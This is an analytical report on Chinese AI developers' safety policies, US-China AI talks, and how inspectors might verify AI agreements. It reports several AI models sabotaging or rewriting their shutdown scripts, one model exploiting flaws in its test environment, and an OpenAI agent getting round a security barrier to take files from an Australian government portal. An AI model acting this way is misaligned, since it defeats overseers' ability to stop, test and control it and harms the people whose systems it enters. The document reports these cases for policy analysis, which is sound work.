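Some companies have since begun to do more. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese report that ByteDance's research unit will be the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a department for alignment and preparedness. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that the department began with a drive to hire ten researchers. That is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size. Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before it published the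 weights, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. The institute did not grade ByteDance or Moonshot.

The US and China differ most in outside testing. OpenAI invites several outside groups to test its models, many of them before release. The best outside tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came from the US and British governments.

### DeepSeek's shutdown tests

DeepSeek became an exception in November when it paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, the August version of its main open-weight model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee beforehand. These are good terms, but the prospect of future contracts may still give a paid tester a reason to be lenient.

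Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro through its online interface for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the results with those of the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the shutdown tests, V4 Pro rewrote the script meant to switch it off in 40% of cases. The figure fell to 12% with the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers (范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*).

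The 40% figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the model. Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Turning on the guardrails raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

V4 Pro had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act in secret for long, so a refusal to shut down would probably have had little effect. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not complete an attack on a real online target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology measures.

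The shutdown figures are hard to interpret because the model often noticed that it was in a test. The 40% figure would be too low if the model behaved better than usual because it recognised the test, and too high if it treated the script as part of a puzzle. The researchers also saw it look up answers and exploit flaws in the test environment, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. A separate group, apparently Fangcun AI, had reached similar conclusions in October.

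Resistance to shutdown is not peculiar to Chinese training. In May 2025 the US group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The tests are too different to compare their percentages.

### DeepSeek's policy on open weights

On 3 December, eight days after Concordia AI's findings came out, DeepSeek published a risk management policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns a new model to one of three tiers, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes as follows:

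- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish their weights after a normal safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need further analysis, safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish their weights only if the remaining risk is well below its red lines and the committee approves.

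DeepSeek also promises to test every model without guardrails before publishing the weights, and to approve open weights separately from its online service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But the red lines depend on expert judgement rather than numerical thresholds, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and staff, and consults outside experts only when needed.

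The tiers are based on the premise that a model weaker than one already on the internet adds little danger. This is often true, but it means DeepSeek's caution depends on what its competitors release. If Moonshot publishes a stronger hacking model, DeepSeek's next one can drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. OpenAI's exception for when competitors release high-risk systems works in much the same way.

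The tiers also do not account for price, though V4 Pro's low price may make it more useful for mass attacks than stronger models. Based on Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro 0813 would count as L1 in every area, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases. Whether the policy would have held it back therefore depends on what the "normal" assessment requires. DeepSeek does acknowledge that a model's tendencies matter as well as its abilities, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

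Much of DeepSeek's policy may have more to do with EU regulation than with Chinese regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risk areas as systemic risks, and the policy's title uses the EU's term. The EU gained the power to enforce its rules on such models in August 2026, according to Mills. The policy also draws on the red lines in the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, so the organisation that tested DeepSeek's model also helped write the standard DeepSeek now uses.

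### Neglect or a late start

Until this autumn, strong evidence supported the view that Chinese companies neglect catastrophic risk. They released some of the world's most capable open-weight models without a published framework, did poorly on risk assessment and broke at least one international promise. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese industry was mainly concerned with chip restrictions, filing and content compliance.

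The other reading is that Chinese developers resemble US companies of a year or two ago and face a state better able to compel them. DeepSeek's policy came three years after the first version of OpenAI's and almost two years after Meta's. On this measure, Chinese companies are much further behind in safety than in capability, where the lag is about six months. OpenAI wrote its policy when its best model was GPT-4, while DeepSeek published one only after it had a model similar to GPT-5. So Chinese developers are taking these precautions at a more dangerous stage than US companies did, even if they are taking them in the same order.

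The gap could also close because American companies weaken their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It attributed their fuller safety frameworks partly to approaching legal deadlines in the US and Europe. If American companies publish more when the law requires it, Chinese companies probably would too.

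The Chinese state can compel its companies, which pass its content tests and label their output because they would otherwise lose access to the Chinese market. But it hasn't yet used that power against catastrophic risk, and in May an expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought Beijing had put the subject on its agenda but hadn't settled its position. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The US government also has more power than the second reading assumes. In June, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds.

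Policies and speeches can't settle whether a developer takes safety seriously, because a negligent company would also produce them if they helped it sell models abroad. Decisions that delay or weaken a product are better evidence. According to 刘, Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January for safety reasons. The closest Chinese example is Moonshot's decision to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, which was a smaller sacrifice than a two-month delay.

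On present evidence, DeepSeek and Moonshot look more like companies that started late on safety than companies that neglect it. Alibaba has yet to show much of the progress that either has made. DeepSeek's first L2 or L3 model will be a better test, especially if the ethics committee keeps the weights private while a competitor publishes similar ones. For the government, the clearest evidence would be a law requiring companies to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights, and a penalty for a company that skipped the tests.

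## What the two governments have agreed on AI

The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on what AI developers in either country may build or release. Since 2024 they have reached two understandings about keeping humans in charge of weapons, promised several times to talk, and made a plan to warn each other of accidents.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by China's state broadcaster, officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and its global governance. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while China's Foreign Ministry said it had objected to US restrictions on the country's AI industry.

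Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this in nearly the same words, which makes it their firmest understanding on AI.

The Lima statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the AI systems that might inform that decision. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. Washington gave up little by agreeing to the statement, because the same rule had been US policy since 2022 and neither government offered to show the other how it was complying.

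CCTV's chronology lists no AI talks between Lima and May 2026, and no second round after Geneva. Donald Trump and Xi met at a South Korean air base in 2025, but the programme reports no result on AI from that meeting.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

In May 2026 Trump made the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. During the visit, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, much as Biden and Xi had in 2023.

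Officials first discussed the subject in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that they did so during trade consultations. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

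In Geneva, diplomats and national security officials led the delegations. AI is now on the agenda of the officials who negotiate tariffs, including Bessent, who raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers in July. This gives the talks access to senior officials who meet often, but also exposes them to trade disputes. When Bessent spoke to Vice Premier He Lifeng by video on 6 November, the Chinese side complained about new US restrictions. The Chinese account of the call, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), doesn't mention AI.

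### The September texts compared

The Washington summit ended on Friday 25 September. That day Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published a fact sheet, and the Chinese government followed with its own statement on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

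| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

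The substance is the same, and the difference in names comes from Trump. He dislikes the word "artificial", which he says implies that the technology is fake, and on 29 September he ordered the US government to call the technology "super intelligence" instead. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it.

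The name could still cause trouble later. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, but the US government now uses "super intelligence" for any AI, including a customer service chatbot. This matters little for an exchange of views, but in a treaty that imposed obligations, the two governments would have to agree on whether "SI" meant all AI or only the most powerful systems.

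Both texts are very short. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". Berkowitz says it's unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The quoted passages also don't specify who takes part in the dialogue or how often it meets.

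One reason was lack of time. Chinese officials involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, that the two sides had left the specifics for November. Its early October article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what they should settle: a shared scale of risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; which incidents to report, how fast and with what information; and what happens if a government fails to report one. The article also calls for more countries to have a say in AI governance. This conflicts with US policy. In November Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

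### How an incident channel would work

Officials and commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was in fact a telegraph link. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to starting a nuclear war by mistake during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, partly because messages between them took too long. They signed a memorandum on a direct line in June 1963 and had it working by August.

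The comparison shows how quickly two hostile governments can set up such a link, but the two cases differ in what the governments could report over it. The US and Soviet leaders controlled their own missiles and would normally know if they had fired one. AI incidents start inside companies, so a government can report only what a company has noticed and passed on.

An OpenAI accident in Australia shows the limits of a hotline between governments. In June 2026 a security barrier stopped one of the company's AI agents while it was collecting Australian health data. According to CCTV News, the agent found a way round the barrier, entered a government institute's data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this only in August and informed Australia by email on 10 September, nearly three months after the event. A hotline could have shortened only the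 delay after OpenAI's discovery, and only if the company had been obliged to tell Washington at once.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for each country to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Incidents involving open-weight models would be even harder to report. If a criminal in a third country used DeepSeek's weights to attack a bank, Beijing might learn of it from the news. The channel therefore suits closed models better, and the strongest of those are American. If both governments reported honestly, the United States might well have more to report, and Beijing would learn something about an unreleased model's capabilities from each report on it.

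It's also unclear whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, a US think tank, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it already was. Five weeks later, Bessent still listed it as something the two sides expected to do. Bessent's account is the better guide because he is responsible for the talks and spoke later. The two September texts create the channel but don't require either government to use it.

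### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place or, if it did, who attended. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would come. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

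Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither the official Chinese account of that meeting nor Bessent's remarks to CNBC afterwards, as reported by Reuters, mention a separate round of AI talks. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri (2026) on what the AI dialogue should cover next. Its photo caption still described the next round as set for November.

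The word "exchange" is vague enough that either government could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had referred more specifically to a "round to be held in November". A missed date would be a poor start, but one delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence about whether the talks will last, since the earlier dialogue began on schedule and then stopped after Geneva.

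### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

He described the agreement inconsistently. In one version it covers "any military decisions", in another only "major military actions", and in a third it forbids launching a major operation "without a human being involved". The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the third would allow a swarm of them if an officer had ordered the attack.

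Even the strictest version of the rule doesn't specify what the human has to do. CCTV News retells a CNN report from September in which a US intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely and found that the identification had come from AI. If the officer hadn't checked, US forces would have boarded the ship by mistake without breaking the rule Bessent described, because humans were involved throughout.

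In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it covers all AI, and weaker because Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than as an agreement between the leaders. Xinhua doesn't mention military decisions. Trump and Xi may have said more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have described a general remark about human control as an agreement about military decisions.

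Neither Reuters nor Xinhua mentions a written text. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is a US official's description of a conversation, and much weaker than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

### Whether Chinese progress led to the talks

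Officials have mostly treated the talks and the competition as separate. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that US companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, so the US government was willing to talk about safety while restricting Chinese developers.

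Observers have made the connection more readily. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor in AI. In July, former US officials argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, as reported by Chow (2026), that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument applies to any country with strong models, whether or not it is catching up.

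The dates suggest that Chinese progress alone did not bring Washington into talks. The Geneva talks took place in the month the Chinese lag reached 14 months, its longest since 2023. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks, just after CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind and two months before Kimi K3 came out. The detailed work came in September, after K3, but also after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems and prominent Americans had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. A channel for incidents is a more natural response to those accidents than to a strong Chinese model. Chinese progress may have made Beijing a more obvious partner, but no official has said so publicly in the accounts of the September and November summits.

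### Principles and channels, but no duties

An agreement can state a principle, open a channel for talking, oblige the parties to act, or give them a means of checking on each other. The results so far are all of the first two kinds:

| Result | Date | Kind | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks | May 2024 | channel for talking | separate accounts |
| Human control of nuclear use | November 2024 | statement of principle | both governments, nearly the same words |
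| Agreement to resume talks | May 2026 | channel for talking | Chinese state media |
| AI (or SI) Dialogue | September 2026 | channel for talking | both governments, separate texts |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | channel for talking | both governments, separate texts |
| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | statement of principle | Bessent only |

The nearest thing to an obligation is the date for the next exchange, which commits officials to meet but requires nothing of developers. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could help if an AI system misread a ship or an aircraft, but it isn't specifically about AI. Neither side has given the other a way to check a claim about a model, a data centre or a weapon.

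Topics for a first obligation have already been raised. Yuyuan Tantian's article calls for a deadline for reporting incidents, with consequences for missing it. Abiri proposes that the talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That is close to Abiri's subject, but it would leave each country free to ignore what it learned.

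A duty to report incidents would be the easier of these to agree on, because it would not slow any developer down. The three months in Australia showed that Washington and Beijing would first have to make their own companies report quickly. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for US-China relations, which could include such a duty. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

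## Whether a smaller gap makes a safety agreement more likely

The dialogue and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing created in September place no limits on developers. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies them as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive towards each other. She doesn't count them as arms control, because they don't restrain either side and include no verification or enforcement.

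A safety agreement in the stricter sense would limit what developers in both countries may train or release. China's progress gives Washington more reason to accept equal limits, but it also lowers the chances of an agreement by leaving both governments less time to catch violations.

### Why a smaller gap could help

A country confident of winning has little reason to accept limits. Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 10 and the loser 2, the expected harm from racing is 3 for each country, and an equal agreement is worth 5 to each. A country that wins with probability p expects 10p + 2(1 − p) − 3, or 8p − 1, from racing, so it prefers the agreement if p is below 0.75. With a 90% chance of winning, the United States expects 6.2 from racing and refuses. With a 60% chance, it expects 3.8 and accepts. China accepts in both cases.

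In this invented example, the two countries together get 6 from racing and 10 from the agreement, whatever the odds. A smaller gap makes an equal agreement acceptable to the leader, but it doesn't increase the combined gain from agreeing. Even if the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race, an unequal agreement worth 7 to the United States and 3 to China would leave both better off than racing.

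Washington also has to believe that its odds of winning have fallen, and there is little sign of that. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) quotes Trump as writing in September that "we are leading China, and all others". After Kimi K3 came out, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described three questions that occupied people in Washington, all about competing with China: how tightly to control access to US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

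A stronger argument is that one country's AI accidents could harm the other. When Chinese models were far behind, a mistake by a Chinese developer could do little harm in the United States. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches an Anthropic model from June at cyberattacks, Americans have a direct interest in how careful its developer, Moonshot, is. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in cooperating on safety even if it doesn't trust China, share its frontier models or slow down.

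Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare AI competition to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Neither gains by leaving while the other is still hunting the stag, so each needs only to trust the other to stay. For Babic and Wong, catching the stag partly means preventing dangerous mistakes, such as a reckless use of AI in a conflict. The comparison fits only if both governments fear such mistakes more than they want to be first. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that a catastrophe would hurt both countries, but disagreed about how likely one is.

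China also has more to offer in a safety agreement than it did two years ago. It could withhold the weights of dangerous models, report accidents or admit inspectors, while a country far behind could only promise to stay there. In the September essay that ABC News quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that slowing AI worldwide depends on cooperation with China, whose AI he considers far ahead of any other autocratic country's.

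### Why it could hurt

Simon Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. In the example above, China would be better off with the unequal agreement than with a race it would probably lose. It might still refuse, because a leader that stays ahead can break the agreement later and race from a stronger position.

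A common ceiling could solve this problem. Both countries would develop AI up to an agreed level of capability and then stop. China would reach that level about six months after the United States, so neither country would be permanently behind. The leader gives up less when the gap is smaller, because the United States would have to wait six months for China instead of two years.

Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, has a ceiling of this kind. The two countries would sign in 2029, pause when AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035, and start again in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower to estimate how long such a pause could last. It assumes that the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it had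 as much compute as the leader.

This matters because a country deters cheating only if it can discover a secret project while there is still time to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding one. Their chance of finding it is 72% over 12 months but only 37% over 4.4 months. To have a 72% chance within 4.4 months, they would need a 25% chance each month. By Gan's estimate, deterring the stronger follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

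The time to respond also shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, so a cheater could make the same progress faster each year. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. In month 19, it drops below 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, only about half of Plan A's five-year pause.

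These dates depend on Gan's assumed payoffs and on a scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe if nobody slows down. The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of months. Both followers in his model start six months behind, so the difference between them comes from how fast each can advance without the leader's help. China would be harder to police if it trained strong models on its own chips than if it depended on US models, even with the same lag.

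The ceiling that China might accept has a similar weakness. Once both countries had reached it, either could overtake the other by cheating briefly. Gan finds that an agreement between equally capable countries lasts only if a cheating country would need a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage.

The number of developers seems a weaker objection. Two governments would sign the agreement, and Beijing can compel dozens of companies if it chooses. Inspectors would also watch data centres, and there are far fewer large data centres than people who can download a model. Released weights are the harder problem, because they let developers in countries outside the agreement start close to the frontier.

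### The US–Soviet nuclear talks

The Soviet Union twice rejected proposals that would have preserved its disadvantage in nuclear weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed to hand them over once an international body controlled all nuclear material. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had several times as many of these as the Soviet Union, which refused again.

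The history of US-Soviet arms control supports the view that agreement becomes possible when the follower has caught up. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. In 1972 the two governments froze the number of missile launchers and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

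But the means of verification had changed too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spying. The first successful American spy satellite had flown only in 1960. Moscow had long objected to foreign inspectors, so satellites may have mattered as much as parity. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) attributes the later cuts in nuclear arms to both sides realising that a nuclear attack would be a disaster for the attacker even if nobody struck back.

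Beijing may also draw a different lesson from this history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes a recent meeting in Beijing where he mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The comparison with missiles also fails because the technologies differ. Missile silos take a long time to build and satellites can photograph them, while model weights fit on a few hard disks, which makes them much easier to copy and hide. Missile parity was also fairly stable, because a few extra missiles made little difference to a country that already had a thousand. A few months' lead in AI might grow quickly once AI systems do the research.

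SALT's main loophole has a close parallel in AI. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals grew. A limit on chips would leave developers free to get more capability out of each chip, as DeepSeek did with V3.

### What inspectors could check

Most proposals for verification start with chips, because chips can be counted and training a frontier model requires a very large number of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in known data centres, and finding hidden ones.

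The process would begin with each government declaring its data centres and chips. Others could check the declarations against sales records. Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming their owners. Its catalogue of very large data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, so an outsider often knows who owns a chip but not where it is.

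Inspectors could practically follow each new advanced chip from the factory to the data centre because so few companies can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Tracking chips from Chinese factories, such as Huawei's, would require inspectors inside China.

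At known sites, inspectors could use cameras and measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests asking whether declared work is plausible, since a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulation would look suspicious. It also recommends checking the plans of new data centres for hidden rooms. If doubts remained, inspectors could switch the chips off.

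Hidden data centres are the weakest point in verifying an agreement. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek V3 in about 12 days, and would need nine or ten months for a run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Epoch AI attributes some chips to China without naming an owner, and one percent of those would roughly fill such a site.

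A cheat could also split a training run among several small sites or hide a single larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that inspectors would have trouble detecting an underwater data centre once it was built, though they might notice the ships laying its power cable. Repairing chips underwater would be very hard, so an old mine would be a more practical hiding place. Inspectors could still find small sites through whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines several methods.

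As training methods improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have to look for smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two tasks do. But starting an agreement early makes it much easier to verify, because if inspectors tracked every new chip from the day it took effect, they would need to search only for chips made before then.

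Counting chips would do little to limit distillation, which can take a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier training run, as it did when DeepSeek trained a Qwen model on R1's answers. Inspectors also couldn't count the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of verifying limits on research itself, much of which doesn't involve a large training run or a new building.

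*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows from the ABM Treaty. The United States and China would each use their own satellites and other intelligence to check on the other, and would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Both would also receive all inspection results unfiltered, so neither would depend on an international agency's judgement.

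Many of the best technical tools for verifying an agreement don't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for them, but inspections reveal more confidential information than those tools would. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same fear, and they would have more to lose than Chinese developers, who already publish many of their methods.

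Embedded evaluators may be a compromise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving outside testers the same access as employees and calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. If Chinese companies did the same with Chinese evaluators, each government could receive findings from the other country's laboratories without sending its own people into them, but it would have to trust evaluators who live under the other country's laws.

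### Four forms of cooperation

A government can cooperate on some things with a rival it hardly trusts. The table lists four forms of cooperation, from the one that requires the least trust to the one that requires the most.

| Form | How each side could check | Who gives up more |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | compare reports with outside evidence | the side with more incidents |
| Shared test methods | run the tests itself | United States |
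| Common threshold for releasing weights | download and test each published model | China |
| Limits on training | chip records, inspections, intelligence | depends on the limit |

Incident reports work whatever the size of the gap, because a country needs a warning whether the escaped model is ahead of or behind its own. They still require some agreement on details. As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the US–China channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on how to define an urgent safety concern and that they share research.

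Sharing test methods would help Chinese developers more than American ones, since Chinese developers have less experience testing for dangerous abilities. The risk of sharing depends on the test. A good cyber test contains working hacking exercises that a developer could use to train a stronger hacking model. A test of whether a model disables its own shutdown script reveals much less that an attacker could use. The two governments could share tests for loss of control first and, for biology and cyber, keep the tests secret or share only the scores.

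Safety methods can also make models more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it then helped turn language models into useful products such as ChatGPT. A US company that shared its latest alignment methods might therefore shorten China's lag. Some methods, though, would benefit Americans more if Chinese developers also had them. If researchers found a way to make refusals hard for users to remove from a model's weights, the United States would benefit from its use in the next Kimi model.

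A common threshold for releasing weights would be unusually easy to verify, because outsiders can test published weights. CAISI and UK AISI already test Chinese models without permission, and could show that a model was above the threshold without inspecting chips or data centres. But the weights would already be public by then, so the threshold would have to deter violations or be paired with a test before release.

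An agreement to keep the most capable models closed would mainly restrict Chinese developers, because their American competitors already do this. Beijing would probably want something in return. US companies could give Chinese banks and power companies early warning of software flaws found by closed US models, which would also protect foreign businesses that use the same software. A six-month lag suits this exchange because a US model would find the flaws some months before a Chinese model could exploit them.

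Limits on training need all the verification described above, and neither government has come close to accepting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes speed limits in US law to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit on both countries would preserve the gap between them, again leaving China in second place.

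For now, the first two forms look achievable, and a threshold for weights is the most useful form that the governments could verify. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

### Chip controls as leverage

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual agreement. Export controls are the obvious way to make that threat, but it works only if the United States would relax the controls once China complied. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out relaxing them in return for an agreement.

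In December 2025, Trump allowed sales of better Nvidia chips to China without asking for much in return. The Carnegie Endowment could see nothing that he had received for them, and noted that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products. According to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), China did not even want the chips.

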